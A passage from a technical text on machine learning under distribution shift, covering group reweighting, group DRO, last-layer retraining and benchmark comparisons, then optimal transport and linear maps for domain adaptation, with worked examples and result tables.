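Subsampling has an advantage in networks that can fit every example, because discarding examples can move the decision boundary permanently, while the effect of weights fades. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives another reason, which applies to maximum-margin classifiers when extreme values are fairly common. The larger a group is, the closer its most extreme examples come to the other class. These examples push the boundary into the smaller group's region, and subsampling the groups to equal size removes this effect.

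Reweighting by sampling can behave like subsampling if training stops early. Idrissi and colleagues' best reweighted network on Waterbirds stopped training after three epochs. With equal sampling across groups, three epochs draw each waterbird on land about 64 times on average but include only about 64% of the landbirds on land.

### Group DRO

Equal weights do not guarantee equal losses, because some groups are harder than others. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) adjusts the weights during training to follow the losses. It looks for the parameters θ that solve

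min over θ of max over q of Σ q(g) R̂_g(θ)

where R̂_g is the average training loss in group g, and the weights q(g) are non-negative and add up to 1. In its simplest form, each training step works as follows:

1. Calculate the current loss L(g) in every group.
2. Multiply each weight q(g) by exp(η L(g)), where η is a chosen step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Update the network to reduce the weighted loss Σ q(g) L(g).

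Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.2 and 2.0, and η is 0.1. After one step, the harder group's weight is 0.54, and if the losses stay the same, it reaches 0.86 after ten. As the network improves on this group, the group's weight grows more slowly and may fall. Sagawa and colleagues' version processes examples from one group at a time and takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

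If the loss is convex in the parameters, some fixed set of weights gives the same solution as group DRO. But finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem, and they may not exist for neural networks.

Group DRO does little for a network that fits every training example, because its training loss is then close to zero in every group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore limited the fit with a strong L2 penalty or early stopping. The table shows worst-group accuracy on test images.

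| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, until the network fits the data | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

The limits made ERM worse. A network that cannot fit all the training data has to make some mistakes, and ERM puts them in the rare groups, where they add least to the average loss. Group DRO spreads the mistakes more evenly across groups. Its average accuracy was at most 3 points lower than ERM's under the same limits.

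Small groups also overfit more, so their training loss is further below their test loss. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding C/√n_g to the loss of a group with n_g examples, where C is a constant they tuned. With the L2 penalty, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points.

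With every method tuned, group reweighting came close to group DRO in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (88.0% against 91.4%) and CelebA (83.3% against 88.9%). It failed on MultiNLI, where it reached 64.8%, against 66.4% for ERM and 77.7% for group DRO. The MultiNLI task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and words like "never" are a shortcut to the answer "contradiction". Reweighting appears to have overemphasised the rarest group at the expense of others.

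### Guessing the groups

Labelling the background of every training image is expensive. *Just Train Twice* (2021) introduced a method, JTT, that uses a classifier's own mistakes to guess which examples belong to the rare groups:

1. Train an ordinary network for a small number of epochs.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Train a new network on the full data, with each of those examples repeated a chosen number of times.

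On Waterbirds, a network that has learned little besides the background will misclassify mostly waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. But it can also misclassify an image because the image is blurred or mislabelled, and JTT repeats those images too. The first training run also can't be too long, because the network would memorise the exceptions and leave no misclassified images for JTT to repeat.

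JTT needs no group labels for training, but it normally uses a small validation set with group labels to choose the length of the first run and the number of repetitions. *SAGE*, a 2026 paper by Luo, Zhao and Liu, lists published CelebA results with and without such labels. JTT's worst-group accuracy was 81.1% with them. Without them, it fell to 40.6%, below the 44.6% listed for ERM.

### Retraining the last layer

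A network that relies on the background may still have learned what waterbirds look like. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) therefore keeps the network's features and replaces only its last layer. The method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), trains an ordinary network, freezes everything except the last layer, and fits a new linear classifier on a small set of held-out data in which all groups count equally. In one common version, the new layer minimises

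(1/G) Σ R̂_g(v) + γ‖v‖²

where G is the number of groups, R̂_g(v) is the average loss of last layer v in group g, and γ sets the strength of the L2 penalty.

The held-out data matter when a group is small. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, fitted the last layer of the same networks on either group-balanced training data or group-balanced validation data. On Waterbirds, whose smallest training group is 56 waterbirds on land, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% with training data and 92.5% with validation data. On CelebA, whose smallest training group has 1,387 examples, the figures were 87.6% and 89.4%. The 56 waterbirds are few, and the networks had already learned their features partly from them, so those features may separate them better than they separate new images.

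DFR can only reweight features that the network has learned. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested DFR on realistic medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Subsampling compared with more complex methods

Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The table shows the resulting worst-group accuracy on test data.

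| Method | Group labels for training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| JTT | no | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Class reweighting | no | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Class subsampling | no | 82.4% | 79.9% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| Group reweighting | yes | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
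| Group subsampling | yes | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | yes | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Group DRO's lead over group subsampling comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, subsampling averages 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that subsampling does worse on MultiNLI because few of its sentences contain a negation word, so most examples offer no shortcut and discarding them wastes useful data.

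Subsampling also took about 5 minutes per epoch, compared with 39 for group DRO, and depended less on careful tuning. Without early stopping or a strong L2 penalty, subsampling's average fell by 1.5 points, while the averages for group reweighting and group DRO fell by 10 to 12. Class subsampling did badly, possibly because it can discard much of a small group by chance.

The ERM baseline depends heavily on the set-up. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 85.5% in this study, 60.0% in the standard training run of Sagawa and colleagues, and 32.2% for Li and colleagues, whose networks had no pretraining. A method that reaches 85% could therefore be a large improvement over ERM in one study and no improvement in another, so comparisons are safest within a single study.

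### The 2023 benchmark

In 2023, Yang and colleagues compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, training more than 10,000 models. In the hardest setting, neither the training nor the validation data had group labels, so methods that use them treated each class as a group. Across the datasets, worst-group accuracy averaged 59.9% for ERM, 60.1% for JTT, 64.5% for group DRO and 66.2% for DFR.

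DFR's gain over ERM comes entirely from four datasets. Its worst-group accuracy was higher by 34 points on CheXpert (a collection of chest X-rays), 20 on Waterbirds, 16 on CelebA and 11 on another chest X-ray dataset. On the other eight datasets, it was slightly lower on average.

To find out why, Yang and colleagues separately rebalanced the training of the features and the training of the final classifier. The table shows how many points worst-group accuracy changed compared with ERM, grouped by each dataset's main type of shift.

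| Rebalanced part | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | Unseen attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Final classifier | +8.1 | 0.0 | +11.9 | −0.4 |

Under spurious correlation and class imbalance, ordinary features were good enough, and a balanced classifier made better use of them. Under attribute imbalance, only better features helped, as one would expect if the network has seen too few examples with the rare attribute. With unseen attributes, neither form of balancing helped. Pretraining on larger and more varied image collections consistently improved worst-group accuracy in the image experiments.

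#### Choosing a model without group labels

Worst-group accuracy can rise and fall sharply during training, so much depends on when training stops. On six of the datasets, Yang and colleagues compared several stopping criteria with the best choice possible in hindsight. Stopping at the highest average accuracy cost 15.0 points of worst-group accuracy on average, and 31 points on CheXpert. Stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy cost only 1.8 points. This criterion needs class labels for the validation data but no group labels. (Unsupervised domain adaptation lacks even the class labels for its target.)

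Worst-class accuracy probably works well because the worst group often belongs to a rare class, as blond men do in CelebA. If every class contained a neglected group of the same relative size, worst-class accuracy could look fine even though the classifier did badly on those groups.

#### The cost in precision

Raising worst-group accuracy can mean more false alarms. If the groups are the two classes in the earlier example with two normal distributions and class 1 at 10%, lowering the threshold from 2.10 to 1 raises worst-group accuracy from 46% to 84% but reduces precision from 74% to 37%. Yang and colleagues also found in their experiments that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision.

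### Results with and without group labels in 2026

The table combines published worst-group accuracies collected in *ProME* and *SAGE*. The original studies used different training set-ups, so small differences mean little.

| Group labels | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ERM | 74.9% | 46.9% | 55.6% |
| None | XRM + group DRO | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.2% |
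| None | SAGE | 89.5% | 85.7% | – |
| Validation data, to choose settings | JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 69.3% |
| Validation data, to fit the last layer | DFR | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Validation data, to fit the last layer | ProME | 93.1% | 89.3% | 78.7% |
| Training and validation data | Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 70.0% |

XRM infers the groups and passes them to group DRO. On these three datasets, this combination averages 83.1% without group labels, almost the same as the 83.4% for group DRO with true labels. Group labels therefore matter less on these benchmarks than they did for earlier methods.

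SAGE generates new images instead of repeating old ones. It clusters the training images by the features of a pretrained network, assuming that images with the same background tend to fall in the same cluster. It then fine-tunes the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce images of each class and cluster. Some of these images fill out the rare clusters in the training data, and others form a balanced set for retraining the last layer. Luo and colleagues note that a rare cluster may reflect a difference in pose or lighting instead of a shortcut. SAGE also benefits from the very large image collection used to train Stable Diffusion, so it does not show what a method could achieve with the original training images alone.

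ProME trains a network briefly, then splits the training data in half according to how clearly the network's features support the correct class. Images that conflict with a shortcut should tend to land in the half with weaker support. Further training penalises differences between the two halves. Finally, ProME retrains the last layer of several saved versions of the network and keeps the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data.

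Most of ProME's accuracy on Waterbirds seems to come from retraining the last layer. Wang and colleagues tested four variants of the earlier training. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 69% to 81% before the last layer was retrained, but only from 90.3% to 91.6% afterwards. Removing the penalty from one variant raised its final accuracy slightly, from 90.3% to 90.7%. Choosing among several saved versions of the model helped more on CelebA, where it raised worst-group accuracy from 86.9% with a single version to 89.3%.

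### Generative classifiers

The generative classifiers that did well on Waterbirds learn P(x|y), so they have to account for the bird as well as the background. Li and colleagues used no group labels to train them or choose their settings. The classifiers' worst-group accuracy was also 19 points above ERM's on CelebA, at 69.4%, and 8 points above it on CivilComments, at 61.4%. Class-balanced training came close on CelebA, at 68.9%, and reached 58.1% on CivilComments. On tissue slides from an unseen hospital, the generative classifier was 90.8% accurate, 12.5 points above ERM. Li and colleagues trained all of these models from scratch, so the scores are not comparable with those in the previous table.

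Li and colleagues used CivilComments to test whether the benefit comes from learning more about the text or from learning it separately for each class. They trained the same type of language model in three ways. Worst-group accuracy was 35.7% when the model learned to predict the label from the comment, 35.4% when it also learned to predict the comment's words, and 61.4% when it learned to predict the words given the label. Learning about the text was therefore not enough on its own. However, predicting the words given the label lowered average accuracy from 91.4% to 79.8%.

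Generative classifiers put more weight on features that vary less within a class, which helps only if those are the core features. In an artificial problem with normally distributed features, a generative linear classifier put almost no weight on the shortcut after as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands to do the same. When Li and colleagues made the core feature four times as variable, the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression both on average and on the rare groups.

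Diffusion models (image generators that work by removing noise) are also slow classifiers. To classify one image, the model has to add noise to the image many times and measure how well it removes the noise, separately for every class. Li and colleagues say this currently takes too much computation to be practical.

### Deciding which groups to collect

Groups may not need to be equal in size, although this is a common target when collecting or resampling data. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated the average accuracy over four groups for about 118,000 training mixes in a model with normally distributed features. The balanced mix scored 92.1%, and a tenth of all mixes scored above 91.8%. In tests of 343 mixes on each of four image and text datasets, many unbalanced mixes matched or beat the balanced one.

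They then calculated which change in the group shares would raise this average fastest, using an estimate of how easily the network's features separate the classes and the attribute values. The best change often differs from moving the shares towards balance, which matters when an analyst can collect only a limited number of new examples.

In one test on a version of Waterbirds, a classifier trained on the original mix of groups had a worst-group accuracy of 37.6%. Repeating examples until the groups were equal in size gave 36.6%, while repeating them to reach the calculated mix gave 54.1%. Pan and colleagues chose the original mix because their theory predicted a large difference, so the typical gain is probably smaller. They also report a test in which they discarded examples, but its baseline result contains an error, because the worst-group accuracy listed is higher than the average over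 all groups.

### Tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models, which predict a new row from a table's labelled rows, can also be inaccurate on rare groups. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026), Kim, Jo and Chae simulated four groups, two of which made up 90% of the labelled rows. TabPFN-3, one such model, averaged about 66% accuracy over the groups and had 31% accuracy on the worst one.

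TabPFN-3 assigns each labelled row an attention weight and computes each class's probability by adding up the weights of the rows in that class. In the simulation, labelled rows from the same group received 97% of the attention for a typical test row from a common group, but only 23% for one from a rare group. The prediction for a typical rare-group row therefore depended mostly on rows from other groups.

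Kim and colleagues clustered the rows within each class to estimate the groups, then used group DRO to train a small part of the model (8,320 parameters, or 0.016% of the total) that adjusts the attention weights. After training, 56% of the attention from a typical test row in a rare group went to its own group.

The table shows worst-group accuracy on real data, averaged over several tasks.

| Data | XGBoost | TabPFN-3 | TabPFN-3 with group DRO |
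|---|---|---|---|
| Five tabular benchmarks | 46.0% | 47.9% | 72.6% |
| Census income, same state | 66.1% | 66.8% | 71.1% |
| Census income, different state | 64.3% | 64.2% | 68.3% |

The average accuracy over groups also rose on the five benchmarks, from 73.8% to 79.3%. This average counts every group equally, so accuracy on the original mix could still have fallen. The same approach improved the average worst-group accuracy of four other tabular foundation models, including TabPFN-3.5.

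Gains on census income were smaller, and some results got worse. When the training and test data both came from Massachusetts, group DRO lowered TabPFN-3's worst-group accuracy from 77.0% to 70.9%. When the model was trained on Massachusetts data and tested on Michigan data, it fell from 71.9% to 66.4%. The method uses estimated groups, so improving accuracy for the worst estimated group does not guarantee an improvement for the worst real one.

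## Moving source data onto target data with optimal transport and linear maps

Reweighting does not change the source examples' feature values, so it does not help if the Long Beach laboratory's cholesterol test reads 30 points too high. A patient who gets 210 in Budapest would get 240 in Long Beach, and no weighting of the Budapest records can teach the classifier the right risk for a Long Beach reading of 240. A mapping method adds 30 to every Budapest reading, keeps the labels and trains the classifier on the altered records.

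### What mapping assumes

Courty, Flamary and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal Transport for Domain Adaptation*, write the assumption as

Pₛ(y|x) = Pₜ(y|T(x))

where T is an unknown transformation that turns source inputs into target inputs. P(x|y) changes because T moves the inputs of each class, but every example keeps its label. It must also be possible to undo T. If the new test reported every reading above 200 as 200, no method could recover the difference between 210 and 260.

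Without target labels, mapping methods must infer T from the distribution of the target inputs. They look for a transformation that makes the source inputs resemble the target inputs, and assume that it also maps each source class onto the same class in the target data.

Suppose the average cholesterol reading is 210 in Budapest and 240 in Long Beach. If the Long Beach test reads 30 too high, adding 30 to the Budapest readings is correct. If Long Beach patients really have higher cholesterol, this is a covariate shift, and a classifier trained on the adjusted Budapest data would give a patient with a true reading of 240 the risk of a patient at 210. The unlabelled data look the same in both cases, but someone could tell them apart by sending the same blood samples to both laboratories.

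Even when T exists, matching the inputs can swap the labels. Suppose the two classes form identical clusters centred at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and T rotates the data around the origin by an angle θ. The squared distance from a class's old centre to its new one is 2 − 2cos θ, and the squared distance to the other class's new centre is 2 + 2cos θ. After a rotation of 60°, these are 1 and 3, so a method that moves the data as little as possible pairs the clusters correctly. After 120°, they are 3 and 1, so the method moves each class onto the other, and a classifier trained on the moved data gets every label wrong even though the inputs match perfectly.

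### Shifting, stretching and rotating

The simplest maps shift and rescale the inputs. Zhang, Schölkopf and colleagues (2013), in *Domain Adaptation Under Target and Conditional Shift*, use a separate location-scale map for each class:

x′ = w(y) x + b(y)

where w(y) stretches each feature and b(y) shifts it. This can describe a treatment that lowers cholesterol in heart patients and leaves healthy patients alone. In the earlier example, class 0 follows N(0,1) and treatment lowers the mean of class 1 from 2 to 1, so both stretches are 1, b(0) is 0 and b(1) is −1. The source labels determine which shift each example gets. The method has to fit the maps and the target class proportions together, so that the moved classes add up to the target distribution.

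Using a separate map for each class can match the target inputs but swap the classes. Suppose the two classes have the same shape, class 1 lies 2 units above class 0, and the target is identical to the source. Shifting class 0 up by 2 and class 1 down by 2 then reproduces the target inputs exactly, as long as the class proportions are exchanged too. To rule out this solution, either the classes must differ in shape or the method must favour small changes.

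Other methods apply one linear map to all classes. Let mₛ and mₜ be the average source and target inputs, and Vₛ and Vₜ their covariance matrices, which record how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. CORAL (correlation alignment) removes the source covariance and puts the target covariance in its place:

x′ = mₜ + Vₜ^(1/2) Vₛ^(−1/2) (x − mₛ)

The linear map between Gaussians also matches both the mean and the covariance, but it moves the data as little as possible:

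x′ = mₜ + A(x − mₛ), with A = Vₛ^(−1/2) (Vₛ^(1/2) Vₜ Vₛ^(1/2))^(1/2) Vₛ^(−1/2)

With a single feature, the two formulas agree. If readings have a mean of 210 and a standard deviation of 30 in Budapest, and a mean of 240 and a standard deviation of 36 in Long Beach, both formulas map a Budapest reading x to 240 + 1.2(x − 210), so 240 becomes 276.

With several features, the Gaussian map and CORAL can differ. Suppose that two uncorrelated source features u and v have mean 0 and variances 1 and 4, and that the true transformation turns them into 2u + v and u + 2v. The Gaussian map recovers this transformation exactly, so it sends the point (1, 0) to (2, 1). CORAL sends the same point to about (2.3, 1.6), even though the data it moves match the target covariance exactly.

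Vega and Greiner (2022), in *Domain-shift adaptation via linear transformations*, explain why matching means and covariances does not determine a unique linear map between two datasets. After rescaling both datasets to mean 0, variance 1 and no correlations, any rotation or reflection preserves these properties. Their method therefore searches for the rotation or reflection that makes the rescaled datasets most alike, according to a kernel measure that compares more than means and covariances. The search can stop at a local optimum, and a two-dimensional simulation had four of these.

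Vega and Greiner tested the method on 45 tasks, each involving telling two handwritten digits apart, with MNIST as the source and USPS, another collection of digits, as the target. Without target labels, the method lowered accuracy on some tasks, sometimes because it had swapped the classes, an error they call anti-alignment. They then labelled 10% of the target images, roughly 40 per task, and chose the rotation that gave the fewest mistakes on them. This avoided the swaps, and accuracy rose by as much as 48 points.

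### Optimal transport by hand

Optimal transport treats each dataset as a pile of mass and looks for the way to turn one pile into the other with the least total effort, without restricting the map to a formula. According to *Optimal transport meets speech* (Lu and Tsao, 2026), Gaspard Monge posed the problem in 1781 and required all mass at one point to go to a single destination. Such a map may not exist, for instance when one source example has to supply two target examples. In 1942, Leonid Kantorovich allowed mass to split, which turned the search into a linear programming problem.

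For domain adaptation, Courty and colleagues' basic procedure is:

1. Give each of n source examples a mass of 1/n and each of m target examples a mass of 1/m.
2. Calculate the cost matrix, whose entry Cᵢⱼ is the squared distance from source example i to target example j.
3. Find the transport plan γ with the lowest total cost Σ γᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ, where γᵢⱼ is the mass that goes from i to j. Every source example must send out exactly its mass, and every target example must receive exactly its own.
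4. Move each source example to the average position of its destinations, weighted by the mass it sends to each. This is called barycentric mapping.
5. Train a classifier on the moved examples with their original labels.

Suppose that Budapest has a healthy patient with a reading of 180 and a sick one with a reading of 230. Long Beach has two comparable patients, but its faulty test gives readings of 210 and 260. The costs are:

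| | To 210 | To 260 |
|---|---|---|
| From 180 (healthy) | 900 | 6,400 |
| From 230 (sick) | 400 | 900 |

The Budapest patient nearest to the reading of 210 is sick, so a nearest-neighbour classifier would wrongly label the patient with that reading as sick. Optimal transport gives the correct pairing because it has to use both Budapest patients. Before multiplying by the mass of ½, the transport cost is 1,800 for sending 180 to 210 and 230 to 260, and 6,800 for the crossed pairing.

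#### Smoothing the plan

With 10,000 source examples and 10,000 target examples, the plan has 100 million entries, and finding the exact optimum is slow. Entropic smoothing adds the term ε Σ γᵢⱼ log γᵢⱼ to the total cost, which favours spreading the mass over many destinations. Sinkhorn's algorithm can then find the plan quickly by repeatedly rescaling its rows and columns. In the example with four patients, 1/(1 + exp(−2500/ε)) of each patient's mass goes to the right destination.

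| ε | Mass sent to the right patient | Healthy patient moves to | Sick patient moves to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 210 | 260 |
| 1,000 | 92% | 214 | 256 |
| 2,500 | 73% | 223 | 247 |
| Very large | 50% | 235 | 235 |

Too much smoothing moves every source example to the average of the target, which makes the classes indistinguishable. *Beyond Mapping* (2026) warns that poorly chosen regularisation or other settings can bias the alignment.

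#### Using the source labels

The basic transport plan ignores the labels. Courty and colleagues add a penalty that discourages source examples of different classes from sending mass to the same target example. For each target example, the penalty groups the incoming masses by source class, takes the square root of the sum of squares in each group, and adds the results. If two source examples each send a mass of 0.1 to the same target example, the penalty is 0.14 if they share a class and 0.20 if they don't. An alternative penalty keeps similar source examples of the same class close together after the move. If some target examples have labels, an infinite transport cost can prevent them from being paired with source examples of a different class.

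#### What transport can recover

Courty and colleagues proved that exact transport recovers a transformation of the form Ax + b when A is symmetric and positive definite, which means that it stretches or shrinks the data along perpendicular directions. They assume that every target example is the image of exactly one source example. Rotations are not covered. In a test with two classes shaped like interlocking crescents, they rotated the target and compared transport with an unadapted classifier:

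| Rotation | Error without adaptation | Error with exact transport |
|---|---|---|
| 20° | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| 50° | 40.0% | 20.6% |
| 90° | 82.8% | 50.7% |

Transport roughly halved the error at 50°, but at 90° it was no better than guessing.

Barycentric mapping also gives positions only for the source examples in the sample. *Mapping Estimation for Discrete Optimal Transport* (Perrot, Courty and colleagues, 2016) presents a method that learns the plan together with a smooth map that applies to new examples. *Recent Advances in Optimal Transport for Machine Learning* (2023) describes linear, kernel and neural-network versions of such maps.

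That survey also presents transport as a way to match source and target inputs under covariate shift. This can reduce accuracy, as the earlier three-input example shows. A's share falls from 0.5 in the source to 0.1 in the target, and C's rises from 0.1 to 0.5. If A, B and C lie one unit apart, the optimal plan moves a mass of 0.4 from A to B and another 0.4 from B to C. All the examples now at B came from A, so 90% of them have label 1 instead of the correct 20%. At C, the figure is 32% instead of 80%. A classifier trained on the moved data predicts 1 for A and B and 0 for C, which gives a target accuracy of 0.27. The unadapted threshold rule scored 0.51, and importance weighting raised this to 0.73.

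### Transporting inputs and labels together

Joint distribution optimal transport (JDOT) skips the map and learns the target classifier directly. Courty, Flamary and colleagues (2017), in *Joint distribution optimal transportation for domain adaptation*, add a label term to the cost of pairing source example i with target example j:

α‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² + ℓ(f(xⱼ), yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the source label, f(xⱼ) is the current classifier's prediction for the target example, and α sets the weight given to distance. The algorithm alternates between finding the optimal transport plan for the current classifier and training the classifier on the target inputs, using the labels that the plan assigns to them.

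In the four-patient example, a classifier trained in Budapest might place its cut-off at 205 and predict "sick" for both Long Beach patients. With the 0/1 loss, both pairings then contain one label error, so they differ only in distance, which is smaller for the correct pairing. The next classifier learns that 210 is healthy and 260 is sick.

The result can depend on the classifier the algorithm starts with. Courty and colleagues suggest setting α to 1 divided by the largest squared distance, here 1/6,400. If the initial classifier predicted "sick" for 210 and "healthy" for 260, the crossed pairing would cost 1.06, while the correct one would cost 2.28, including 2 for label errors. The algorithm would therefore keep the wrong labels. Courty and colleagues prove only that the procedure's limits are stationary points, which need not be the best solution.

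They also prove a bound on the target error that adds the transport cost JDOT minimises, a term for the sample size, and the source and target errors of a reference classifier that works well on both. A last term accounts for how often the plan pairs nearby examples that this classifier labels differently. As in Ben-David and colleagues' bound, some of these terms depend on unknown target labels, so a low transport cost alone doesn't guarantee a low target error. On the Office-Caltech photographs, JDOT raised average accuracy from 83.9% to 89.0%.

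### What happens when the class balance changes

Ordinary transport has to move all the mass, so a new class balance causes errors just as it does in feature matching. If the classes are split 50/50 in the source and 80/20 in the target, the larger target class must receive 80% of the mass, but the matching source class supplies only 50%. At least 30% of the mass must come from the other class and bring the wrong labels with it. In general, the share that must cross classes is at least

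½ Σ |Pₛ(y) − Pₜ(y)|

This holds for every cost matrix, so better features cannot prevent it. The class penalty cannot prevent it either. Courty and colleagues state that the penalty requires equal class proportions in the source and target, although they add that small differences do little harm in practice.

Suppose class 0 follows N(0,1) and class 1 follows N(10,1) in both the source and the target. A threshold of 5 classifies almost everyone correctly whatever the class balance. With one feature, exact transport matches source values to target values in order, from lowest to highest. If the classes are split 50/50 in the source and 80/20 in the target, some source examples of class 1 land on the upper three eighths of the target's class 0. A classifier trained on the moved data places its threshold at about 0.3, and accuracy on the target falls from nearly 100% to 70%.

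A linear map is less flexible and reduces accuracy less when the shift is smaller. In the same example, it places the threshold at the target mean of 2, which lowers accuracy by less than 2 points. If the target split is 95/5, the threshold moves to the new mean of 0.5 and accuracy falls by 29 points.

Moving whole clusters can also reduce the problem. *Minkowski-Type Wasserstein Metrics and Barycenters for Location-Scale Mixtures* (2026) solves a small transport problem between Gaussian clusters and passes labels along the resulting plan. In the 80/20 case, the larger target cluster would receive 50 parts of mass from the right class and 30 from the wrong one, so its most likely label would still be correct. If the source were split 20/80 instead, that cluster would receive 20 parts from the right class and 60 from the wrong one, and its most likely label would be wrong.

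Training in small batches causes the same problem even when the full source and target datasets have the same class proportions. DeepJDOT, which *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy* (2026) applies to gamma-ray measurements, computes a JDOT plan for each batch while a network learns the features. If there are two equally common classes and each batch contains 32 random examples from each dataset, the class proportions of the two samples differ by about 10 percentage points on average, so about 10% of the mass must be matched to the other class.

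### Rare cell types that run out of mass

Khodabandeh Yalabadi, Dehghani Amirabad and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Marginal Capacity from Geometry in Optimal-Transport Label Transfer*, measured how much damage this causes. They gave each target example the label of the class that sent it the most mass. Their main test used cells of seven types. The source cells were separated from tissue before their gene activity was measured, and the target cells were measured in place. A second test used Office-Home, which contains images of 65 kinds of object in four styles, with class proportions that the researchers controlled.

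The largest source class absorbed cells that belonged to rarer classes. In one run, the combined class of T cells and natural killer cells received 47% of the mass that should have gone to endothelial cells, which line blood vessels. Only 4% went to the endothelial class itself. In 30 of the 33 cases where a class was short of mass, the largest source class absorbed most of the missing mass. The most similar class never did, so similarity did not explain the errors. The wrong labels also had high confidence, so checks on the output rarely found them.

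The source masses were corrected by giving each class a total mass equal to its share of the target. The table shows the results for several estimates of these shares. Rare classes count as much as common ones in macro-F1, but not in accuracy.

| Mass given to each source class | Cells, macro-F1 | Cells, accuracy | Objects, macro-F1 | Objects, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its share of the source | 0.322 | 39.3% | 0.359 | 43.7% |
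| Equal for all classes | 0.512 | 55.7% | 0.396 | 44.8% |
| Nearest-neighbour estimate | 0.556 | 61.6% | 0.428 | 51.8% |
| JCPOT estimate | 0.505 | 59.5% | 0.434 | 53.7% |
| Its true share of the target | 0.623 | 71.8% | 0.515 | 60.6% |

The true shares are unknown in practice, so they have to be estimated. The nearest-neighbour estimate labels each target example by a vote among similar source examples and counts the labels. On the cells, it closed 69% of the gap in accuracy between the uncorrected plan and the plan with true shares, and 78% of the gap in macro-F1. BBSE, RLLS and MLLS, which assume that P(x|y) stays the same, closed at most 18% of the accuracy gap. An inexact estimate can still help, because moving the masses 30% of the way towards the true shares achieved about half of the gain in macro-F1.

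The correction moves mass from some classes to others. In the run with the endothelial cells, correcting with estimated class shares raised the proportion of endothelial cells detected from 4% to 54%, but lowered the proportion of T cells and natural killer cells detected from 95% to 77%. Across the object classes, correcting with the true shares raised detection by 47 percentage points in the tenth of classes with the fewest source examples per target example, and lowered it by 18 points in the tenth with the most.

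The table shows how other changes tried on the object images affected the average detection rate, in percentage points. A class counts as short of mass if it has fewer than 0.15 source examples per target example.

| Change | Classes short of mass | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Use the true target shares | +36.6 | +1.6 |
| Give all classes equal mass | +27.4 | +3.8 |
| Relax the mass constraint as far as tested | +20.8 | +5.3 |
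| Triple the smoothing | 0.0 | −1.2 |

Smoothing spreads each source example's mass over more destinations but does not change the total mass of its class. Relaxing the constraint frees some mass but does not determine which classes should get it. Once the class masses were correct, relaxing the constraint brought no significant further gain.

Simpler methods sometimes did about as well as transport in this study, which makes the improvement a weaker reason to use transport. On the cells, a nearest-neighbour vote with no transport or correction reached a macro-F1 of 0.553 and an accuracy of 62.5%, about as good as transport with the best estimated shares. Transport was clearly better only when both methods were given the true shares. On the object images, a linear classifier trained with equal weight on every class did about as well as transport with the true shares, though the two results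 came from experiments with different class proportions.

### Estimating the proportions and the map together

JCPOT (joint class proportion and optimal transport) looks for the class proportions that minimize the transport cost. Suppose the source classes form tight clusters at 0 and 10 with equal shares, the target has 80% of its mass at 3 and 20% at 13, and the cost is the squared distance moved. If the source classes are reweighted to shares of 80% and 20%, every example moves 3 units and the average cost is 9. With equal shares, some mass has to move from 10 to 3, and the average cost rises to 21. Minimizing the cost therefore recovers the true target proportions in this example.

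If the target clusters are at 6 and 16 instead, the true proportions give a transport cost of 36. Giving class 0 no mass lowers the cost to 20, because the cluster at 6 is closer to class 1. Minimising the cost therefore produces the worst possible estimate. In this example, the method works only while the shift is less than half the distance between the classes.

Kirchmeyer, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues (2021), in *Mapping Conditional Distributions for Domain Adaptation Under Generalized Target Shift*, developed a method called OSTAR that estimates the proportions while a neural network learns the map. It works on the features of a network already trained on the source:

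1. Move the source features with the current map, and weight the classes by the current estimate of the target proportions.
2. Train a classifier on the moved and weighted examples.
3. Use this classifier's confusion matrix to update the proportions, as in BBSE. The moved classes should now resemble the target classes, which BBSE requires.
4. Adjust the map so that the moved data match the target more closely while moving as little as possible, and repeat.

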